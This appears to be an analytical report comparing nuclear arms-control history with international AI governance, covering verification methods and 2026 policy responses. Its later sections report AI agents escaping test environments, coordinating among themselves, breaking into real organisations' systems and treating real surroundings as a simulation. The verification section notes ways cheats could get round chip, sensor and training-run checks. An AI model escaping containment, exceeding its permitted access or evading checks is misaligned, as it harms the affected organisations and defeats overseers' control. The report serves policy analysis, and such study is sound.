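The table shows how long after the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 each of the main agreements came, to the nearest month. It also gives the most relevant event shortly before each one.

| Agreement | Date | Time since Hiroshima | Event before it | Time since that event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Atomic Energy Commission created | 24 January 1946 | 6 months | Hiroshima | 6 months |
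| IAEA statute takes effect | 29 July 1957 | 12 years | No disaster | – |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty signed | 5 August 1963 | 18 years | Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | 9 months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty signed | 1 July 1968 | 22 years 11 months | First Chinese test, October 1964 | 3 years 8 months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty takes effect | 5 March 1970 | 24 years 7 months | First Chinese test, October 1964 | 5 years 5 months |
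| Two conventions on nuclear accidents adopted | 26 September 1986 | 41 years 2 months | Chernobyl, April 1986 | 5 months |

The commission was a forum for negotiation and produced no rules. Excluding it, the shortest wait for an agreement after Hiroshima was twelve years. The Financial Times opinion article *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now* says that the United States proposed UN control within a year of the bombing, but that stability can take decades. The American and Soviet arsenals together held fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

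The IAEA began with President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations in December 1953. No nuclear disaster had just happened, but the United States had exploded a hydrogen device in 1952, Stalin had died in March 1953, and the Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear weapon that August. Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers hand some of their material to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity.

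This avoided the dispute that had ruined the earlier talks, because neither superpower had to disarm or admit inspectors to its weapons plants. Safeguards would apply to the countries that received help. The Soviet Union was suspicious at first but came to share the American interest in supervising what other countries did. Although relations between the two sides were terrible, the conference on the agency's statute approved it unanimously on 23 October 1956, the day an uprising against Soviet control began in Hungary. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *you need to know about the baruch plan*, calls the result "much weaker" than the authority proposed in 1946. That is correct, and the weakness is a large part of why governments accepted the agency.

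There is a stronger case that the test ban came from a disaster. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The 15-megaton explosion was two and a half times as powerful as the bomb's designers expected and about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, one of whom died that September. The Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for an end to testing a month after the explosion, and tens of millions of Japanese people signed petitions against nuclear weapons. Hiroshima probably influenced the reaction in Japan, which had already suffered two atomic attacks.

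Even so, the treaty came more than nine years after the Bikini test. The superpowers could not agree on how many inspections they needed to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. In August 1962 the United States and Britain offered a smaller ban that left out underground tests and needed no inspectors, because other countries could detect explosions in the air from far away. The Soviet Union refused. The missile crisis two months later frightened both John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev. In 1963 Khrushchev accepted almost the same terms. He had also fallen out with China, which opposed the ban, so the crisis may not have been his only reason.

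The treaty was good for public health but did little to slow the arms race. The superpowers carried out more tests after signing it than before, nearly all of them underground. France and China did not sign and continued testing in the open air.

No single disaster led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ireland raised the idea at the United Nations in 1958. France tested a bomb in 1960, Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, and China tested one in 1964. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. The Soviet Union especially wanted to keep it from West Germany, and the two governments could agree on a text once the United States dropped a plan to share control of a nuclear fleet with its European allies. Countries without the bomb promised not to acquire it, under a bargain much like the IAEA's, and the nuclear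 powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty best matches Cooper's remark about the wrong hands. Governments were responding to the spread of the bomb and to forecasts that it would spread further, and they acted before a terrorist or a new nuclear power had used one. The treaty is therefore partly a case of preventive governance, and it supports her argument about AI better than her account of Hiroshima does. But it let the five countries that already had the bomb keep it, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. The United States and China would find a similar treaty on AI easier to accept than other countries would.

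### Why Chernobyl was quick

Reactor number four at the Chernobyl power station, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government first acknowledged the accident publicly almost three days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Five months after the explosion, members of the IAEA adopted two conventions. One requires a country to warn others quickly about an accident that could spread radiation across borders, and the other arranges help for a country that asks for it. The first took effect that October.

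Governments moved this fast partly because much of the drafting was already done. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, experts at the IAEA wrote voluntary guidelines on emergency help and accident reporting, published in 1984 and 1985. Diplomats meeting in Vienna in the summer of 1986 turned similar ideas into binding treaties in about four weeks. They also had an established agency to meet in, which nobody had in 1945.

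The duties were also easy to accept. A government that reports an accident suffers some embarrassment but gives up no weapons and no lead over its rivals. Both sides in the Cold War had reactors, and either could be downwind of an accident in another country. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had a further reason to cooperate because his government's silence had damaged its reputation, and accepting a new duty to report was one way to repair it.

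Tougher rules took much longer, even after Chernobyl. Governments did not adopt a general treaty on the safety of nuclear power stations until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports and carries no penalties. The accident supports a fairly narrow hope for AI, that a disaster could quickly produce a duty to report dangerous incidents, especially if officials had already drafted one. Chernobyl is much weaker evidence that governments would quickly accept limits on their most valuable models.

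### What is left in 2026

Most of the agreements that limited the largest arsenals are no longer in force. The United States left the 1972 treaty on missile defences in 2002, and the 1987 treaty banning medium-range land-based missiles ended in 2019. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the Trump administration then promised a new era of arms control but had not engaged constructively with Russia or China by September. All three countries are modernising their arsenals. The comprehensive ban on nuclear tests, signed in 1996, has never taken effect.

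The Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA and the Chernobyl conventions have lasted. They either restrict countries without the bomb or require fairly little of the countries that have it. Kimball sees growing international agreement that machines must never replace human judgement in decisions to launch nuclear weapons. That would be a preventive rule if it held, but the nuclear powers have not yet agreed on definitions or a way to hold each other to it.

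Even so, the number of nuclear weapons has fallen by more than four-fifths from about 70,000 in 1986. Most of that reduction came without another nuclear attack on a city, as the Cold War ended and leaders in Moscow and Washington both wanted to get out of an expensive rivalry.

### Three ways to read the record

The reading closest to Cooper's is that Hiroshima caused the agreements, but slowly. After 1945 nobody could dismiss the danger as speculation, and every later negotiator knew what a single bomb had done to a city. This is probably part of the explanation. Without Hiroshima, the fallout from the 1954 test might have frightened people less, and leaders might have been more willing to use the bomb in a later war.

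Governments remembered Hiroshima in 1946, when talks failed, in 1963, when talks succeeded, and in 2026, when New START expired. That memory may have been necessary for some of the agreements, but it cannot by itself explain why agreement came in some years and not others.

The second reading is that Hiroshima caused an arms race, and later crises caused the agreements. The first claim has strong support. Zaidi and Dafoe say the use of the bomb sped up the Soviet programme and restarted the British one. Stalin would almost certainly have built a bomb anyway, so Hiroshima sped up the race more than it caused it. The second claim fits the test ban and the Chernobyl conventions, but it fits the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty poorly. It also leaves out the crises that led to no nuclear agreement, such as the Berlin blockade of 1948, the Korean War and the Berlin crisis of 1961.

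The third reading, that agreement followed shared interest more than shock, explains more of the record than the other two. The superpowers agreed to supervise other countries' reactors, to keep the bomb from spreading and to warn each other about accidents, because both gained from each. In 1946 one side had the bomb and the other was determined to get it, so they had little to trade. They first limited their own missiles in 1972, in the SALT agreements, once the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, contrasts SALT with the Baruch Plan as evidence that bitter rivals can cooperate on matters of survival. The change in the balance of power between 1946 and 1972 probably explains much of the difference.

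One weakness of this reading is that historians can nearly always find a shared interest after countries have signed an agreement. It also separates interest from shock too neatly. Khrushchev refused a partial test ban in August 1962 and accepted one a year later. The Soviet Union's military position had not changed much, but during the Cuban missile crisis he had seen how easily a war could start, and a frightened leader may see his interests differently. The best account of the 1963 treaty therefore includes both interest and shock, because a bargain was already available and the crisis made the Soviet Union willing to accept it.

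Cooper's first premise is correct only about the dates. Her advice does not depend on it, and the fuller history gives governments an even better reason not to wait for a disaster. For about a year after Hiroshima, governments produced bold proposals while the Soviet Union and Britain set about building their own bombs. If an AI disaster had the same effect, the United States and China would probably speed up their own programmes while their diplomats argued about inspection. They would have a chance of agreeing within months if a draft agreement acceptable to both had been written beforehand, as the accident guidelines were before Chernobyl.

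## Can AI rules be checked as nuclear rules are?

Disputes over inspection helped defeat the Baruch Plan in 1946, and the superpowers agreed on a test ban in 1963 only after they dropped the part that needed inspectors. An AI agreement could fail for the same reason, because Washington and Beijing are unlikely to restrain their own companies unless each can tell whether the other is doing so. People who want an "IAEA for AI" are usually thinking of the agency's safeguards, which depend on inspectors being able to weigh plutonium and uranium. AI chips are also physical objects, but a trained model is a file, which inspectors can't weigh.

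### How nuclear safeguards work

A country under full safeguards starts by declaring its nuclear plants and material. For each plant, the government sends the IAEA a document describing its layout, the material it will handle and how the operator will track that material. The first details are due as soon as the government decides to build. Inspectors later check the finished building against the design.

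Under the system described in the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the operator then records all nuclear material that enters and leaves each part of a plant, and regularly stops to measure what is there. Inspectors check the records and repeat some of the measurements. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, send samples to a laboratory and measure the radiation or heat that the material gives off. Between visits they rely on cameras and seals. If the seal on a reactor is unbroken, they don't have to measure the fuel inside again.

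The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a country might be able to make one bomb. The figure allows for losses in manufacturing, so it differs from the smallest amount that can explode.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make metal parts for a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds, 1–3 months from used fuel |
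| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same as for plutonium |
| Less enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The times apply if the country already has the factories and has practised with substitute materials. Inspectors need to come more often when the time is shorter.

An invented example shows how the accounts reveal a loss. A plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 90 kg. It should have 310 kg left, but inspectors measure only 300 kg:

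(300 + 100 − 90) − 300 = 10 kg

The IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for". Here it is more than a significant quantity, but that doesn't prove that anyone stole plutonium, because some plutonium sticks to pipes and filters and every measurement has an error. If the typical error in the whole balance is 2 kg, a gap of 10 kg is very hard to explain by chance. At a plant ten times as large with equally precise instruments, the typical error would be 20 kg. Nobody would notice the same loss from the accounts alone, so seals, cameras and surprise inspections matter more there.

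Accounts also miss whatever a government never declares. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was regularly checking its declared material. The agency began work on stronger checks in 1993, and in 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, which countries can choose to accept. A government that accepts it also reports on uranium mines, nuclear research and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit more places and take environmental samples, in which tiny traces of uranium or plutonium can reveal past work. Inspectors had mostly checked that declarations were correct, and these changes gave them much better means of checking that declarations were complete, though the IAEA still doesn't promise absolute certainty.

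The main difficulty for an AI agreement is that the two countries that lead in AI, the United States and China, have never accepted from the IAEA the kind of inspection that such an agreement would require. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, but in the five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, they cover only selected facilities that the governments have offered. American and Russian inspectors did visit each other's missile bases under arms control treaties, but China has never joined such a treaty.

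### Chips

Advanced chips are the obvious thing to count, because developers need thousands of them to train a leading model and a few companies own most of them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI. An inspector could begin with those five companies' records.

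The remaining chips are harder to find. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had moved chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China, about a third of the country's AI computing capacity. The estimate rests on indictments, journalists' investigations and assumptions about how much smuggling goes unnoticed, so its 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If a secret AI project needed 10,000 H100s, the difference between the low and high figures would be enough for about 130 such projects.

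The IAEA compares one nuclear plant's shipments with another's receipts, and trade records allow a similar check on servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. Even if servers were smuggled, the figures don't show who has them now. China also makes its own chips, which don't appear in foreign customs records, though Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

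The US government has begun to ask for something like a nuclear declaration. A January 2026 rule from BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, requires companies applying to export certain advanced chips to have an outside laboratory test every shipment and to list remote users in China and several other countries. But the exporters give this information to the US government, and the Chinese government learns nothing from it about chips in the United States.

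Even if inspectors could count every chip, they would have no AI equivalent of the nuclear "significant quantity", because the number of chips needed for a dangerous model keeps changing. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) deal with this by considering only projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. They avoid defining the threshold by today's best chips because ordinary consumers may own equally powerful hardware in future.

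Counting chips also would not separate harmless uses from dangerous ones. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that a country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so inspectors who find bomb-grade uranium have good reason to be suspicious. But an AI system that helps chemists find new drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, using the same chips.

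### Data centres and electricity

Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites because they have to get rid of so much heat. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite photographs to estimate the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. From the type, size and number of cooling units, they worked out how much heat the buildings could shed, and from that how much power the computers inside could use. They excluded one of the site's three zones because it had too few cooling towers for modern AI chips. In the other two they found four suitable buildings, with room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

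Moving fans and water vapour above a cooling tower suggested that the site was working. Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales, allowing four months for installation, to judge which chips were inside. They concluded that three of the buildings were running about 113,000 Huawei chips. These had the computing power of 81,000 H100s, or 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

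That is a lot to learn without Huawei's permission, but the 90% range runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so this method could not show whether Huawei was keeping to a limit of, say, 100,000. The site was also never secret, and a government that was breaking an agreement would disclose less about its construction. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which follows the work building by building, records an official ceremony before construction began in 2023 and a local government announcement when one of the buildings was finished.

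Published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), which maps more than 1,000 sites and puts the total above 24 gigawatts. The AI computers running in Horinger account for about 170 megawatts, under 1% of that total, so national electricity figures would hardly help anyone find a similar site. A power meter inside a data centre is much more useful because it shows how hard the chips are working, but the owner has to let someone install it.

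### Training runs and remote access

Satellite images cannot show what the chips are computing. Huawei designed the servers at Horinger both to train large models and to run finished ones, and the cooling towers look the same in either case. Checking compliance with a rule against training models above a certain size would therefore require evidence from inside the building.

The developer may not be in the same country as the chips. A Chinese company can rent computing power in a third country and train a model there without importing anything. On 19 November 2026, the United States brought in a rule that BIS (2026) said was meant to prevent companies from using such arrangements to get round American restrictions. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries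 under an American arms embargo.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed that also reflects arithmetic precision. That equals about 760 H100s, or just under 1% of Horinger's capacity. The rule counts linked data centres together and still applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive.

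ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses computing power unless cloud companies have to identify their customers. The new rule gives companies a strong reason to identify them, but it depends on what exporters know, and no inspector looks at the computing work itself. The rule is also an American measure against China, and in an agreement between the two countries, Beijing would want the same kind of records about American training runs.

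### Model weights

Material accounting does not work at all for model weights. If a thief takes 10 kg of plutonium, the plant's inventory is 10 kg short, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so no inventory would show a loss.

Many developers publish their models' weights. Everlyn and colleagues name GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 as the latest in a run of strong Chinese models that anyone can download. Inspectors could count the downloads from an official website, but not the copies that people make afterwards. Klyman and Piliero add that the safety restrictions on a published model are easy and cheap to remove. In January 2025, the American government issued a rule that created an export category for some model weights. It announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it abolished the category in November 2026.

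Unpublished weights might be easier to control. Baker and colleagues think future chips might keep a model encrypted so that only other chips with the same security features could run it. This could protect a model that its owner wants to keep secret, but it would not restrict models that people have already downloaded.

### Proposals for checking an agreement

Baker and colleagues based their plan on published research and interviews with 18 experts, and adapted its framework from one that the IAEA uses. Inspectors would have to establish four things:

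- The developer produced its models and their outputs in the way it declared.
- The models, data and code meet the agreed requirements, such as passing a safety test.
- Known data centres did no other large-scale AI work.
- Nobody has a large hidden data centre or a scattered collection of chips that could do the same job.

They propose six sources of evidence. Each might be enough if it worked fully, and together they would make cheating much harder.

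| Source of evidence | What it would reveal | What the United States and China would have to do | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | A log of what each chip has done | Get chipmakers to adopt designs that both sides trust, and perhaps replace older chips | No proven way to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design |
| Devices on network cables | Data passing between chips | Vet the devices together and let inspectors install them | Nobody can yet prove from this data that a cluster did only the declared work |
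| Power meters and other sensors | How much work the chips did | Admit the sensors and build small computer clusters that both sides trust | Researchers cannot yet predict accurately enough how much power a given task should use |
| Whistleblowers | Violations that staff know about | Protect people who report to inspectors | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Make staff available | Some people lie well |
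| National intelligence | Hidden sites and private plans | Nothing jointly, since each can spy alone | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Checking sensor readings against an operator's declarations would work much like nuclear accounting. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a data centre has 10,000 chips and that power readings over 90 days suggest 840,000 chip-days of work. The operator declares 600,000 for training a model and 200,000 for serving customers, which leaves 40,000 unexplained. If the readings are accurate only to within 5%, or 42,000 chip-days, the gap may be measurement error, or it may be about 440 chips working full-time on something else. Baker and colleagues accept that sensors would miss projects of this size, which is one reason they limit their plan to much larger ones.

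Inspectors would also have to test the declarations. They could repeat parts of a training run on a trusted cluster and see whether the results matched. Researchers still need better ways to recognise code and data designed to cheat this test.

Secrecy was a bigger obstacle than measurement in 1946, and it may be again, because China is unlikely to let foreign inspectors see its model weights. Baker and colleagues propose that sealed devices analyse the data and show inspectors only whether it matches the declaration. The negotiators of 1946 had nothing comparable. But each country would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the devices, and engineers have not yet designed suitable tamper-proof enclosures for the servers.

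Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they say cheats could probably get round the chip features, network devices and sensors until much more research is done. Whistleblower schemes and interviews could start much sooner. These would probably work better in the United States than in China, where an engineer who reported the government to foreign inspectors would be taking an enormous risk, so Washington might doubt that it was learning as much as Beijing.

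*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) starts with what governments might want to know: where AI chips are, whether anyone is using known chips for a large training run, and whether safety test results are authentic. It favours tracking chips over tracking data centres, which seems sensible because chips in several linked buildings can do the work of one large site. It also raises the question of whether highly capable AI would make the checks ineffective, a problem nuclear inspectors never had with uranium.

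Even perfect verification would not make a badly chosen rule useful. Inspectors might confirm that a developer had stayed within a limit on computing power, but the model could still be dangerous. Baker and colleagues treat the choice of rules as a separate unsolved problem.

### Rules that need less checking

How much verification a rule needs depends mainly on what a country could gain by secretly breaking it. If the United States stopped training more capable models and China secretly continued, China might gain a large military and economic advantage. Limits on training and pauses in development therefore need strong verification, which nobody can provide yet.

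Incident reporting needs less checking because, as with the Chernobyl conventions, a government can take part without giving up any lead over its rivals. Other countries benefit from the warnings they receive even if some incidents go unreported. Shared testing standards need even less checking, because a government with a good test for dangerous abilities learns something about its own companies' models whether or not its rivals use the same test.

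Klyman and Piliero suggest borrowing from the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies gave each other notice of dangerous manoeuvres. Governments could similarly notify each other of AI incidents or the start of large training runs. Giving notice of a training run is a bigger concession, because it reveals something about a country's plans to a rival.

These lighter rules still depend on some honesty, because neighbouring countries may not be able to detect an AI failure the way they detected fallout from Chernobyl. Employees willing to report a failure would therefore matter even more than they do in the nuclear industry.

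The safety principles and standards Cooper wanted seem closer to incident reporting and shared tests than to limits on training. Governments could begin without inspectors in each other's data centres, so her proposal is more practical than the nuclear comparison makes it sound. But such rules would not by themselves stop anyone from building a dangerous model or publishing its weights.

If Britain wanted the option of stricter rules later, it could start paying for the missing technology now. Baker and colleagues recommend research funding, pilot projects with national AI institutes and attempts by outside experts to defeat the proposed checks. Britain already has an AI Security Institute that could take part, and this work doesn't require a prior agreement between the United States and China.

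## Have warnings short of catastrophe moved governments in 2026?

By early December 2026, five months after Cooper's essay, no AI system had caused a disaster comparable to Hiroshima, but governments had received several lesser warnings. AI models had broken into real organisations' computers during tests, and some of the people who build such models had asked for slower development. Governments' responses are evidence for or against premise 3 of Cooper's argument, that they can agree rules before a catastrophe.

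A promise that follows a warning may have been coming anyway, because diplomacy follows a calendar. Leaders speak at the United Nations every September, and a new country takes over the G20 every year. The warning is more likely to be the cause if the people making the promise cite it or change their position.

### The warnings

In July the AI company Hugging Face discovered that an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, had broken into its systems. OpenAI then revealed that it had been testing the agent and that the agent had escaped from a secure area. The agent reportedly spent a week outside before OpenAI noticed, and by then somebody had already told the FBI (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August that several OpenAI agents had been communicating and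 working together before the attack. Members of the US Congress demanded urgent action.

Other developers had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed four between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it explained that testers had told its models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

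The British government's AI Security Institute also had an incident while testing models. Its *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise that staff ran 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, an agent acted without permission against real people and organisations on the live internet. Staff contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it on 28 July. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, so the 8% rate is weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use. But the incident does show that government testers, like the companies they check, can lose track of what they are testing.

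Insiders at AI companies also gave warnings. A letter from insiders that Garton Ash cited in August called for a slowdown, and in September Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could threaten the survival of humanity within ten years at more than 10%, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The break-ins were probably harder for a minister to dismiss than Hubinger's personal estimate, because they had happened and the companies had admitted them.

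None of these incidents fits Cooper's worry about AI in the wrong hands. The models belonged to the companies that had built them or were being used by testers as part of their jobs. Rules to keep AI from criminals and terrorists would not have prevented any of the incidents.

### OpenAI's pauses and the European Commission's plans

Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good results. From 20 September to 1 October the company stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it now trains frontier models without a live internet connection and can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The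 company also requires one review before staff may use a new model and another before release.

OpenAI gave the escape as the reason for the September pause, so the link between warning and response is unusually clear. The pause also cost the company money, because its chips sat idle, and rivals could keep working. But no law required either pause, and OpenAI alone decided when to restart. The second lapse came less than three weeks after the first pause was due to end, which suggests the first round of repairs missed something. An eleven-day stop to fix a fault is also much less than the slowdown the insiders wanted.

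European officials have stronger powers. Since 2 August, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, because both had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

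This would be the only one of the main responses backed by law, and the EU passed that law in 2024, before any of the incidents. That is good evidence for Cooper's advice to act early, because officials already had a power they could use when the warnings came. But early rules may also fit the technology poorly. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the Act does not apply to the test environments from which the models escaped.

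### What states promised

The table lists the main international steps between July and November, along with the American agreement with AI companies. The last column is a judgement about the cause of each step.

| Date in 2026 | Step and parties | Promise | Legal force | Likely trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, open to every country | To discuss AI rules | None | An existing UN plan |
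| 16 July | World AI Cooperation Organisation, 29 states at China's invitation | To found a new organisation | A founding agreement between states | An existing Chinese plan |
| September | United States and China | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | An announcement | Rivalry, and perhaps the incidents |
| 21 September | *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, led by Finland and Norway | Support for mandatory tests and independent audits | None | The incidents |
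| 29 September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence, President Trump and AI companies | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Voluntary | Probably the incidents, in part |
| 9 November | Paris declaration, governments, researchers and AI companies | To test for dangerous abilities and share warnings of serious incidents | A pledge | Probably the incidents |
| November | Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen | "Joint guardrails" | No published text | Unclear |
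| 23 November | UN Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados | Support for well-governed AI with benefits that more countries share | None | Partly the Finnish-led call |

The first two steps cannot have been responses to the incidents. The UN had arranged the Geneva meeting well in advance, and China had proposed its organisation a year earlier. The 29 states signed in Shanghai several days before OpenAI revealed where the Hugging Face agent had come from.

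The Finnish-led call is the clearest case of a warning that moved governments. Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched it on the eve of the UN's annual debate. The text, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), opens by referring to "capable AI systems circumventing testing safeguards". Support grew quickly. The Finnish press release, President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), reported 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) reported 21 countries the next day, and Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reported 26 by 25 September.

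The United States and China did not join, so the signatories were asking for strict rules on an industry that mostly lies outside their borders, which is easy for a government to do. They could bind companies that sell AI in their own markets, as the EU has done, but the call did not commit them to that. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, a response from the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions.

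Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, urged countries at the UN to put their differences aside and deal with problems like AI together. The day before, Australians had learned that an OpenAI agent had hacked Medicare, their public health insurance system, according to The Queenslander's *‘Only do it together’* (2026). Officials usually draft such speeches well ahead, so the news may have strengthened his message more than it prompted it.

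### Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump, speaking in the same UN debate, rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, which he called "super intelligence". "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said. *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), a report by the Chinese state agency Xinhua carried in Global Times, contrasts this with António Guterres's proposal for an international framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted countries to be able to audit models themselves instead of depending on "a handful of private actors".

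A week later, on 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord with AI companies. Reuters reported the first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

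The incidents probably contributed to the accord, since they had embarrassed several of these companies and Congress was asking questions. But the White House was already moving towards voluntary checks. Its executive order earlier in the year let companies refuse a review before release, and in August it announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but chose not to publish it, as Hiscott and colleagues reported. The accord at least sets dates that outsiders can check, but it is harder to know how independent an auditor will be when the company chooses and pays them.

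Trump's hostility to global control of AI did not stop him from dealing with China. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* reports that after a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. This may be the best evidence for Cooper in these months. Washington and Moscow set up their emergency line only after the Cuban missile crisis, while Washington and Beijing arranged something similar without a crisis on that scale. The arrangement requires very little of either side, however. All the incidents that companies disclosed between July and September involved American models, so it is still unclear whether Beijing would use the channel to admit to one of its own.

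Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. If the agreement exists, it would be a preventive rule on one of the most dangerous uses of AI. But an oral understanding that only one side has described is a weak basis for further rules, and neither government has said how it would check the other's compliance.

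Smaller meetings took place between the summits. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that AI companies made promises alongside governments in Paris on 9 November. The companies' presence matters because they run the tests and usually learn of an incident first. Two weeks later the Finnish minister Lulu Ranne said that the UN summit in Barbados had heeded the call by Stubb and Støre, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*. The September declaration therefore kept the subject under discussion, but Ranne's government had helped to write it and had every reason to describe it as a success.

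### Britain under Burnham

Burnham became prime minister at about the time OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. He appointed an AI minister who attends cabinet, but almost certainly too soon for the attack to have been the reason. More than 125 British parliamentarians were backing a campaign for the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. The campaign's leader, Luciana Berger, told Ahmed she could not believe how far down the news she had to scroll to find reports of the attack.

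In September Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI when MPs questioned him, partly about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the AI Security Institute. Access to such models is the main source of Britain's influence. In July the Carnegie Endowment (2026) had said that privileged access helps both national security and growth, and noted that an industry of more than 12,500 people had grown up around the institute to test and vouch for AI. Companies give British testers this access voluntarily and can withdraw it.

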